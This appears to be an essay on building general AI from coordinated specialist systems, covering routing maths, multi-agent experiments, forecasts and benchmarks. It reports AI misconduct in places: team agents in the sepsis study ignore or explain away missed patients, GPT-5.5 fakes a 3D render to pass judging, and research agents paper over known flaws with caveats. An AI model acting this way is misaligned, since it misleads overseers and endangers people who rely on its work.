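Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, argues that a single system also needs coordination within it. He regards a language model as a vast store of patterns that still needs a layer to select the relevant ones, check the reasoning, keep track of earlier commitments and decide when to stop. In one experiment, he gave models two examples that used the minus sign to mean addition (7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7), and every leading model he tested then answered 11 to "8 − 3". The models could both add and subtract, and the context determined which they did.

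The experiment supports the slogan, but Chang goes further and denies that training a model to reason can supply the missing layer. That claim is hard to reconcile with models that write long proofs or test their own predictions while learning an unfamiliar game. His remedy also relies on language models debating and questioning one another. If it works, general-purpose models are providing the coordination, as we would expect from the regress argument.

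One reply to the regress is that choosing the right specialist for a task is easier than doing the task. Drexler gives the example of a chemical business, where managing the whole requires little of the knowledge that its chemists, engineers and accountants use every day. A hospital receptionist can send a patient with chest pain to the right department without being able to treat anyone. An orchestrator therefore has to understand less than Step 2 implies.

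The reply works better for some of the orchestrator's duties than for others. Recognising the kind of job may take only a sentence or two of the request. Dividing it up requires some idea of how people do such jobs, for instance that a recording needs transcribing before it can be translated. Judging the result can be nearly as hard as producing it. A manager who reads no Portuguese can tell whether a translation from it is fluent, but not whether it is accurate. Some results are easy to check, such as a proof in a formal language or a program with good tests. For others, the orchestrator needs either its own expertise or a second specialist to check the first, and if the two specialists disagree, it has to decide which to believe.

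An orchestrator could also consist of narrow services, such as one for recognising jobs and another for dividing them. Something would have to coordinate those services, but this chain of coordinators can end in a simple fixed rule, such as "send the job to the nearest service". The brain has general ability without a general part, since no single neuron understands anything. So step 4 doesn't strictly follow, because the understanding may be spread over the whole collection. But learning and evolution connected the neurons, and nobody could have written out the connections by hand. Ngo similarly has no objection to an AGI made of modules, but he expects modules that training has shaped together to outcompete those with roles and links that people can specify.

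Markets can coordinate specialised machines without anyone understanding the whole system. Suppose the office pays $1 for a completed job and charges $2 for a failure, and each attempt costs the machine's owner 10 cents. A machine that succeeds 95% of the time earns an average of 0.95 × $1 − 0.05 × $2 − $0.10 = $0.75 per attempt. One that succeeds 20% of the time would average 0.20 × $1 − 0.80 × $2 − $0.10 = −$1.50, so its owner won't bid. Each owner needs to know only how good their own machine is at this kind of job, and no router has to compare all the machines.

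But the owners in this example are people, who can read the advertisement and estimate their chances, whereas a chess engine can't tell that it would be bad at filling in forms. Somebody must also write the advertisement and decide whether the winner has succeeded, which are the orchestrator's first and last duties. Markets distribute human work well partly because everyone in them can understand a contract, complain about a delivery and learn a new trade when demand changes.

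Technical standards help even less with choosing between specialists. Tomašev and colleagues name two such standards. The Model Context Protocol gives models a uniform way to reach tools and data, and Agent2Agent lets agents exchange messages and tasks. Both make it easier to connect a specialist, but something still has to decide which specialist to use.

### What a mistaken router costs

How good the choosing has to be is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that every specialist scores 95% on its own tasks and 20% on all others, and that the router picks the right one with probability p. The system then scores

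95p + 20(1 − p).

If each specialist scores 95% on its own tasks and 20% on others, a router that picks the right specialist 80% of the time gives the whole system a score of 80%. A general-purpose model that scores 85% on everything does better, even though each specialist beats it on that specialist's own tasks. To match the general model, the router must be right (85 − 20)/(95 − 20), or about 87%, of the time. The table shows how this requirement changes with these scores.

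| Specialist's score on the wrong task | General model's score | Router accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 89% |
| 20% | 85% | 87% |
| 60% | 85% | 71% |
| 20% | 90% | 93% |
| 20% | 94% | 99% |

Routing mistakes matter less when the specialists are fairly good at one another's work, that is, when they aren't very specialised. They matter more as the general model catches up, because each correct choice then gains less to offset them. A job with several steps needs a correct choice at each step, so routing has to be even more accurate.

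A better design uses the specialists only when the router is confident. Suppose it is confident about 60% of the jobs and right about 98% of those, and that it sends the rest to the general model. The score is then 0.6 × (0.98 × 95 + 0.02 × 20) + 0.4 × 85, or about 90%, which is higher than that of either the general model alone or the first router. This optimistically assumes that the doubtful jobs are no harder than average for the general model. The specialists now add five points, but only because the general model handles the jobs the router is unsure about.

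Routers in commercial use mostly choose between general models. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a router that sent easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model that reasoned at length. The router failed for part of the first day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". RouteLLM, a router that researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere described in 2024, more than halved the cost of answering questions in some tests without lowering the quality. These routers save money on questions that either model could attempt. Routing between true specialists is harder, because choosing the wrong one usually means failure.

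### Whether specialists need fewer examples

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that routed specialists have an exponential advantage over a single model because they can learn from far less data. Their argument is about how many dimensions the data vary in. A photograph with a thousand pixels has a thousand dimensions, because each pixel could change independently. But photographs of a cup turning on a table vary only in the cup's angle, so they lie along a one-dimensional curve in the thousand-dimensional space. Liao and colleagues suppose that the data for each real task similarly lie on a low-dimensional surface, and that each task has its own.

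Let D be the number of dimensions of the whole space, d the largest number for any one task, K the number of tasks and N the number of training examples. Leaving out constants, the paper compares the errors as follows:

single model: N^(−1/D)

routed specialists: K × N^(−1/d)

If D is 10, d is 2, K is 5 and the target error is 0.1, the single model needs N = 10¹⁰ (ten billion) examples. The specialists need 5 × N^(−1/2) = 0.1, which gives N = 2,500. The difference grows with D.

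The formula for the single model assumes that it exploits no structure in the data and has to fill the whole ten-dimensional space with examples. Almost every learner does better. For example, a program could store the examples from all five tasks and copy the answer of whichever is nearest to the new input. If the tasks' surfaces are well separated, the nearest example will nearly always come from the right task, and its distance will depend on how densely the examples cover a two-dimensional surface. This program therefore needs roughly as much data as the five specialists combined, and it needs no router. The specialists' exponential advantage comes from the assumption about the single model, and it disappears when that model can exploit the same structure.

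Liao and colleagues first derive the result for a router that makes negligible mistakes, and then estimate the mistakes separately. For a neural-network router, the error rate grows in proportion to √(K/M), where K is the number of specialists and M is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and constants ignored, the error rate is 10% for a hundred specialists and 20% for four hundred. In the routing example, a 20% error rate was enough to make the system fail. The estimate also favours the router over the single model. Both receive the same ten-dimensional inputs, but the router's error falls with the square root of the number of examples because the paper assumes that a network of fixed size can learn to route. With a similar assumption, the single model's error would fall just as fast.

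The paper also says there is a best number of specialists, because as K grows, specialisation reduces one part of the error while routing increases the other. In the formula as printed, however, both parts increase with K, so the best number is one. The claim could hold if dividing the work more finely also makes each task simpler, which would lower d. That is plausible for some kinds of work, but the derivation doesn't establish it.

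The remaining assumption is that tasks are separable. To estimate the harm from a routing mistake, Liao and colleagues assume that tasks rely on entirely different features of the input, so a specialist in one has almost no useful information about another. Nothing learned from Portuguese would then help with Galician, which rules out the main advantage of a general model. The derivation fairly describes unrelated tasks with plenty of data and easily recognised inputs, such as chess positions and chest X-rays. It has little bearing on office work, where most tasks share a language and many share the same documents.

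### Experiments on teams of agents

Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to coordinate more easily than people. The agents can exchange information very quickly, they may be copies of one model, and a single orchestrator can in principle deal with all of them directly, without layers of management. Experiments so far have had mixed results.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and type of team. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave teams and single agents the same tools and instructions and a matched limit on total steps. They tested four types of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program combined their outputs. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, decentralised teams had discussion among the agents, and hybrid teams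 had both. The table gives the single agents' average success rate where the paper's text reports it, and the range of relative changes across the four types of team.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Single agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Junior financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
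| WorkBench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Running a computer by typed commands | – | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | – | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in the game *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The financial tasks are much like the one in the patchwork example. The success rate on them rose from 34.9% with a single agent to 63.1% with a team led by an orchestrator. The team's agents could research regulations, company filings and news at the same time, whereas the single agent worked through them in sequence and ran out of steps before it had gone far enough.

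The *Minecraft* tasks had the opposite structure, because each step depended on the one before. To make a certain kind of wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, laid out six blocks and made the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third to do the work. Dividing the steps gained nothing, and the messages used up steps that the team needed for the task. Kim and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the team having to compress what has happened into messages, whereas a single agent remembers all of it. Ngo had the same kind of difficulty splitting his essay between services.

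They also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, but decentralised teams gained 6% on the office tasks, where single agents already succeeded 63% of the time. The statistical model behind the threshold explains about 37% of the variation in performance, and two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks each, so a single task changes the score by five percentage points. The AI models tested also date from 2025. If the tendency persists, teams will be worth using on fewer tasks as models improve.

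In the study, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, and teams with an orchestrator 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not how many more mistakes the teams made. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Having an orchestrator check the work before passing it on does seem to help.

Coordination also costs money. By the study's measure, centralised teams had an overhead of 285% compared with a single agent. If all of that overhead were billed as computation, a team would use 3.85 times as much as a single agent, and its members would have to be about a quarter of the price of the general model to break even. A very small specialist could be that cheap, but the overhead would use up much of the saving behind the economic argument for a patchwork.

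The overhead depends on the size of the team. *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks's 1975 book on software projects, explained that adding programmers to a late project makes it later because each newcomer has to communicate with the others. Eight people can form 28 pairs, and sixteen can form 120. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern when AI agents developed applications. The amount of text processed per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams, so beyond that size the total grew faster than the team. A larger team might still be worthwhile if it did better work, but the finding doesn't support joining a thousand specialists by letting them all talk to one another.

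Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) show in *Aligning AI Teams* that a team can also lose sight of the purpose of the whole job. They asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 at $4,000 each. Even if the other 73 cost only $500 each, the average would be $1,445, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and staying within budget.

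In one version, a single agent did all the work. In the other, a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents running on the same model as the manager. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was on average 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's, or about 17 more missed patients out of 28. The difference was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task but the smallest on another, so more capable models did not always do worse in teams.

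Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have observed among bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program as a whole. When they did find that it was missing patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or treated it as someone else's. Users usually want an agent to stick to its assigned part, but here no agent had been assigned the whole program. Neither reviewing one another's work nor a group chat reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the entire system and make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any part of the program.

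The teams didn't lack knowledge, because the same model built much safer programs when it worked alone. The project manager assigned and divided the work competently enough, but someone also had to examine the combined result and act on what they found. This complicates the reply that choosing who does a task is easier than doing it. The safety lead who took on this job was no more capable than the other agents, so the remedy required authority rather than extra intelligence. It also required an agent that could understand every part of the program, and no collection of narrow specialists contains one.

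These experiments all joined general-purpose models rather than specialists as narrow as a chess engine. The models could read one another's messages and take over one another's work, which should make coordination easier. Such a team can also avoid the need to coordinate by leaving the job to one member, which the office's three machines can't do.

### A general model with specialised tools

Most developers who want to use a narrow machine now make it a tool for a general-purpose model. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result as text. For example, a language model asked for the best chess move can send the position to the chess engine Stockfish, read the reply and explain it to the user. In 2019, Drexler expected that neural networks would come to use conventional software much as people do, for tasks such as physical simulation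 and symbolic mathematics.

Using tools avoids some of the problems that teams of agents have. Kim and colleagues count a model with tools as a single agent, because all the planning and reasoning stays in one place. Stockfish needs only a chess position as input, so little information is lost when the model passes work to it. Splitting the work among several agents tended to reduce performance most when the task involved many tools, probably because each agent had a smaller share of the budget for using them.

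As orchestrator, the general model still has to recognise that it needs a tool, supply the right input and notice when the output makes no sense. This is easier if it could make a rough attempt at the task itself. If a model that plays chess moderately well sends Stockfish the wrong position and gets back an absurd move, it will notice. A manager who reads no Portuguese could not catch a similar error in a Portuguese text.

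Such a system gets its generality from the general-purpose model. Removing the chess engine would only make the system worse at chess, while removing the model would leave a set of tools that somebody else had to direct. The tools improve performance at particular tasks, sometimes enormously, but add little to the range of jobs the system can take on. The model can also write new tools when a task requires them, as GPT-6 Astra did for the maze game. This is close to the collection Drexler described, which included a service for making new services, except that here a general-purpose model makes the services, chooses between them and checks their work.

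## From single tasks to whole jobs

An orchestrator can assign a job's tasks only if somebody has identified them. The office's manager never had to do this for the employee, who learned what the job involved by doing it. Machines might therefore beat people at every listed task and still be unable to do the jobs the list describes. Many AI researchers seem to expect this, since they forecast machines that can do every task decades before machines that can do every job.

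### Two forecasts of almost the same event

Katja Grace and colleagues have asked AI researchers about both milestones in a series of surveys. For the first, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 people replied. High-level machine intelligence comes "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, defines full automation of labour as the point "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines can do each one better and more cheaply than people. The table shows the date by which the combined forecasts gave each milestone an even chance of arriving.

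| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap is puzzling if a job is only a bundle of tasks, because machines that could do every task could then do every job. Both milestones' definitions include physical work, so slow progress in robotics can't explain the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that the later date also depends on businesses putting the machines to use, but Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption".

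The order of the questions may explain part of the seven-decade gap between the dates given for all tasks and for all occupations. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone asked about "every task", a phrase that brings no particular task to mind. But this effect is unlikely to explain the whole gap, and respondents may also have sensed that jobs contain something that lists of tasks leave out.

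According to the same review of forecasts, the 2023 survey was still the most recent large one in early 2026. The smaller expert panel of spring 2026 gave a median year of 2050 for AGI. It avoided the puzzle because its definition of AGI judged machines on each occupation by the share of tasks they could do.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports an earlier survey, from 2019, that defined human-level machine intelligence in almost the same way as coverage. Machines reach it when they can "collectively" do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations.

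Progress on that list has been quick. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge models' attempts at more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from O*NET, collecting over 60,000 evaluations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, by 2030 they will succeed 88 to 97% of the time on most such tasks. Success required only "minimally sufficient quality", and the researchers chose tasks that a language model could attempt. Even so, 2030 is much earlier than 2047 or 2116.

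### What a list of tasks leaves out

O*NET describes a typical occupation in about twenty tasks. An office clerk's list includes answering the telephone and keeping records. It doesn't include noticing that the customer who left a message in Portuguese this morning placed the same order yesterday. Employers don't write down tasks like this because employees do them unasked. Someone could add them to the list, but they differ between offices and change whenever the work does.

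Telephone operators once made up more than half the workforce of AT&T, which was the largest company in the United States for most of the twentieth century. Inventors had built mechanical switches that could connect calls in the 1880s, and AT&T began to install them in the late 1910s. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, argue that the company took nearly a century to automate this one function because almost every other activity in the business had grown up around the operators, so AT&T couldn't replace them without changing those activities too. This is evidence about the difficulty of reorganising a company more than about the limits of machines, since a company that started with mechanical switches wouldn't have had the same trouble. But it shows how much an existing job can involve beyond its main task.

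Employees also carry context from one task to the next. A designer remembers why the director rejected the last chart, whereas a benchmark question usually comes with everything needed to answer it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 realistic tasks from their own organisation, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. They left the models to find the background themselves and marked the results by the standard they apply to employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the criteria on average. Hong tested the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model reached the employee standard. Eleven tasks from one research group are a small sample, but the models that fell short are among the strongest available.

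Responsibility for the result is harder to define. Part of it is legal or social, and the surveys exclude that part by instructing respondents to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The rest is a skill. A responsible employee compares the finished work with its purpose, admits when it has gone wrong and starts again if necessary. The teams of agents that built the sepsis program were poor at this, though each agent did its own part competently.

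Single agents can be poor at it too. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the main questions from two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after poor-quality tests, and they gave up their most ambitious aims within a day. Their own automated reviews found many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents just added caveats and carried on. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of their budget for calls to AI models unspent. Two papers are too few to establish a success rate, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But the agents' logs show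 that the failures seldom came from a lack of ability at any particular step.

### How errors build up

Reliability would matter even if the list of tasks were complete. Suppose that filing a customs form takes twenty steps and that a mistake in any of them spoils the form. If mistakes are independent, a machine that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 0.98²⁰, or 67%, of its forms. To complete 90%, it would need to get each step right 0.9^(1/20), or about 99.5%, of the time, which means making about a quarter as many mistakes. On a job with a hundred steps, the 98% machine would succeed 13% of the time.

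As with the Portuguese message, catching mistakes can reverse the ranking. An employee who gets each step right 97% of the time, but notices 80% of her mistakes and redoes those steps once, ends up getting 99.3% of steps right (0.97 + 0.03 × 0.8 × 0.97) and completes about 87% of the forms. If the machine could check its work equally well, it would complete about 92%.

Checking and retrying therefore make the simple calculation wrong only if someone notices the mistake, the step can be repeated, and the second attempt has a fair chance of a different result. A sent email, for example, cannot be taken back, and a machine that has misapplied a customs rule will probably make the same mistake again.

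The calculation also fails if mistakes cluster. If the machine gets every step wrong on the 2% of forms with illegible handwriting and every step right on the others, it scores 98% on each step and also completes 98% of the forms. A machine with that score on every step could complete from 60% to 98% of the forms, depending on how the mistakes are distributed.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, measures this kind of reliability with 544 very simple questions in families of four close variants. In one question, a model must look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Small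 error rates compound even on questions this simple, since four independent tries at 97% accuracy all succeed only 89% of the time.

The same five models scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they could do the tasks, but not reliably. That is useful to people who can recognise the right answer among several, but of little help to those who need the machine because they can't. Extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text, and pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

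Kelly and colleagues built each family in the exam from an easy question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the models would presumably be more reliable on ordinary simple tasks. The results show that a machine can be excellent at research mathematics without being completely reliable at simple tasks such as counting mugs.

### When the weakest step sets the value

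In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch because a rubber seal called an O-ring had failed. As The Scaffold's *the work that remains* recounts, the economist Michael Kremer used the accident in 1993 to illustrate a theory of production in which the qualities of the steps multiply. In a simple version,

V = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where V is the value of the result, B is its value if every step goes perfectly, and each q is the quality of one step, from 0 to 1.

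With four steps at 0.9 and a fifth at 0.5, the result is worth 33% of B. Making the four good steps perfect raises this to 50%, while bringing the weak step up to 0.9 raises it to 59%. Improving the weakest step is worth more as the other steps get better.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time between tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Suppose a worker has six hours for three tasks, and the quality of each task is the number of hours spent on it divided by four, up to a maximum of 1. Two hours on each gives qualities of 0.5, and their product is 0.125. If a machine takes over one task and does it at 0.5, no better than the worker did, the worker has three hours for each of the other two. Their quality rises to 0.75, and the product of all three more than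 doubles to 0.28. If the machine then takes over a second task, also at 0.5, the worker does the last one perfectly, but the product falls to 0.25.

An employer who compared machine and employee one task at a time would miss how the tasks in a job depend on one another. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks are interdependent, the usual indices of exposure to AI, which add up the automatable tasks in a job, overstate how many people machines will displace. Workers' income can even rise, because the tasks left to them become more valuable.

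The model doesn't fit every job. A clerk who gets one letter in ten wrong has still written nine good ones, because the chances of success multiply only across the steps within a letter, not across separate letters. Machines could take over such work one letter at a time. Checking also weakens the effect of multiplication, because someone can fix a bad step before it ruins the rest.

Dividing a job between people and machines also takes time. Suppose a machine does the first and third steps of a job, and a person would do the second five minutes faster than the machine, but each handover takes ten minutes. The firm saves time by leaving all three steps to the machine. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, call an unbroken run of automated steps a chain, and show that firms may sensibly give a machine steps where people have the advantage. They also find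 that steady improvement in AI can bring uneven gains in productivity, because two short chains join into a long one once a machine becomes good enough at the one step between them that needed a person. Mertens and colleagues' finding that AI's ability at single tasks rises smoothly is therefore compatible with sudden changes in whole jobs.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 complete pieces of paid work, including architecture, animation, music and data analysis. Most were bought from freelancers who had already done them for clients. Each project comes with the client's brief, any files the freelancer needed and the finished work, which took a median of 11.5 hours. The AI gets the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's, and the AI succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would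 accept its work as at least equally good.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI agents' submissions and missing parts in 36%. One video ran for eight seconds when the client had wanted eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues first tried marking each project against a detailed list of requirements, but found that work could meet every item and still fall below a professional standard, especially in design, so they switched to a single overall judgement.

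The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by the middle of 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November. If every project consisted of twenty independent steps, success rates of 83%, 91% and 96% per step would produce these three scores. A moderate improvement at single steps can therefore look like a large improvement at complete projects.

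Test conditions for the agents have also improved since 2025. In its mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the critic accepted it or the money ran out. This improved the results, as the arithmetic of checking predicts.

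Automated judges still pass much more work than human evaluators do. The researchers had adjusted an AI judge to agree with human evaluators on older models, but it put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, while people put it at 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to have modelled in 3D. Catching the fake required opening the 3D model in the right software, which the AI judge couldn't do reliably.

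The models' success rates were flat or rose slightly with the time the freelancer had needed, which doesn't fit the reliability arithmetic. If projects failed because small errors built up, long projects should fail more often than short ones. The models couldn't do some quick jobs, such as writing down the notes of a piece of music, but finished some long ones in minutes. Across such varied work, the kind of step a project requires seems to matter more than the number of steps. This is closer to the O-ring model, in which one bad step can spoil a project of any length.

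The projects behind Fable 5.2's score of 41% span 23 categories of work, and hardly any single person could have done 41% of them to a professional standard, so the score isn't a fraction of one freelancer's ability. The model may already be more general than one freelancer, but it still fails more often than it succeeds when compared with the hundreds of specialists whose work set the standard. The index also leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, both of which are a large part of many jobs. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the model "almost" AGI for intellectual tasks on a computer, but notes that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

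### Research at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks from its own staff without human help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Unlike in the freelance projects, agents failed more often on longer tasks, perhaps because OpenAI's tasks resemble one another more.

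The rates also depend on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs (watching for problems while a model learns), 35% at launching those runs and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. If a project needed one task of each kind, and the results were independent, agents would complete all three unaided about 7% of the time. A researcher who steps in where an agent fails can still gain a great deal, as OpenAI's researchers evidently do. In an internal poll reported by Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to having both a mid-career engineer's help and a model from 2024.

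Infobae also reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. People tend to delegate tasks they expect an agent to manage, and they have had months to learn which tasks those are. The figures therefore reflect both how capable the agents are and how well people choose what to delegate.

Success on real tasks lags well behind success on benchmarks. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of the difference arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a factor of three or four, which Naam attributes to the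 messiness of real work. Benchmark designers choose tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and few tasks at work are so clear.

The tasks that agents can't do may come to take up most of the job. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects hard-to-automate tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' time and possibly limit the pace of progress. People there still set priorities and judge results. The researchers responsible for the main stage of training GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas. But for GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, so coming up with ideas may not remain a human task for long.

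Jobs also change once machines take over some of their tasks. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of people who once did arithmetic for a living. When electronic calculators replaced them, they could train for other work that the calculators couldn't do. Mazeika and colleagues expect AI to be different, because a system that could do all of today's remote work, without merely having been fitted to it, would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs as they arose. That is reasonable for a single model that has learned to handle all 240 projects. But 240 specialised machines, each built for one project, could also score 100% on the index without being able to take on a new project.

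## Why software and physical machines improve at different speeds

Machines that together did all of today's computer work would still leave out cooking, plumbing, nursing and most building work. These jobs are partly physical, so they need physical machines as well as programs, and physical machines have lagged behind. The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* notes that language models helped prove the Riemann hypothesis while robots still struggle to fold a bedsheet. One reason is that physical machines have a longer *iteration cycle*, the round of changing a design, building it, testing it and learning from the result.

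### How long one cycle takes

Suppose the office's linking program sends some recordings to the wrong machine. A programmer can change a line, build the new version in seconds, and test it on stored recordings within minutes. Every office that uses the program can have the new version the same day. The table compares these times with rough, typical figures for other products.

| Product | Change | Build | Test | Distribute |
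|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Minutes to days | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to hours | Hours |
| Large trained model | Days to weeks | Weeks to months | Weeks | Hours |
| Advanced chip | A year or more | About three months | Weeks to months | Months |
| Robot | Hours for software, months for a new hand | Weeks | Weeks to months | One robot at a time |
| Airliner | Years | Years | A year or more | A few dozen a month |

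The developer of a large model can change the training data or settings quickly, but must then run thousands of chips for weeks or months to see the effect. How often a new model takes the lead gives some idea of the pace of improvement. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year from March 2023. By July 2026, no later model had led for much more than three months. The lead can pass between companies, so a single company's development cycle may be longer than these periods.

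A chip designer sends the finished design to a factory, which makes a set of masks, the stencils used to project the circuit onto silicon. For the most advanced chips, the masks cost tens of millions of dollars. If the first chips have a fault that software can't work around, the designer pays for new masks and waits for the factory to make the chips again.

Robot makers also have to find out how long parts last. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that Reflex, a company in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. Bending a wire that many times, at one bend a second, would take 231 days. Testing a hundred wires at once would make the result more reliable, but it would take just as long.

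Airliners have the longest development cycle. Boeing launched the 787 programme in 2004, the plane first flew in 2009, and it entered service in 2011. Press estimates put the cost above $30 billion. Boeing launched the 777X programme in 2013 and in 2025 postponed the first delivery to 2027.

Two differences explain most of the contrast with software. One is that software costs almost nothing to copy. When cars run by Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, one new program could correct the whole fleet, which *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts at 4,488 vehicles. But each additional car has to be built.

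The other difference is that a failed test of a program breaks nothing if it runs on a computer set aside for testing. A humanoid robot from a big Chinese manufacturer costs around $50,000, according to Hindustan Times. If such a robot wrecked itself in one of every hundred tests, each test would cost an average of $500 in broken robots. A million tests, which is not many for a program that learns by trial and error, would cost $500 million.

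### How the gains compound

If every cycle improves a product's performance by a fraction g, then n cycles multiply that performance by (1 + g)ⁿ. At 2% per cycle, a team that completes a cycle every week reaches 1.02⁵² = 2.8 times its starting performance in a year, while a team that completes one every quarter reaches 1.02⁴ = 1.08 times. After five years, the multiples are 172 and 1.5.

The gain per cycle is rarely the same, though. A team that has to wait three months will save up its best ideas and test them together, and would keep pace with the weekly team if it gained 29% each time. Easy improvements also run out. If each week's gain is 5% smaller than the last, the weekly team ends the year at about 1.45 times its starting level. Large language models don't fit the weekly pattern either, because their training runs are long and depend on chips, which also have slow cycles.

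Simulation lets physical machines improve with some of software's speed. A simulated robot can repeat a movement many times in seconds, though this takes computing time. Nvidia, which makes both chips and simulation software, says its latest platform cuts the time needed to set up a robot from several weeks to a few days, according to NDTV Profit's *NVIDIA's Latest Robotics Breakthrough* (2026). But a robot trained this way may be what Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls a "blind gymnast", which performs a practised routine well but fails when it meets something that wasn't in the simulation, such as a kerb.

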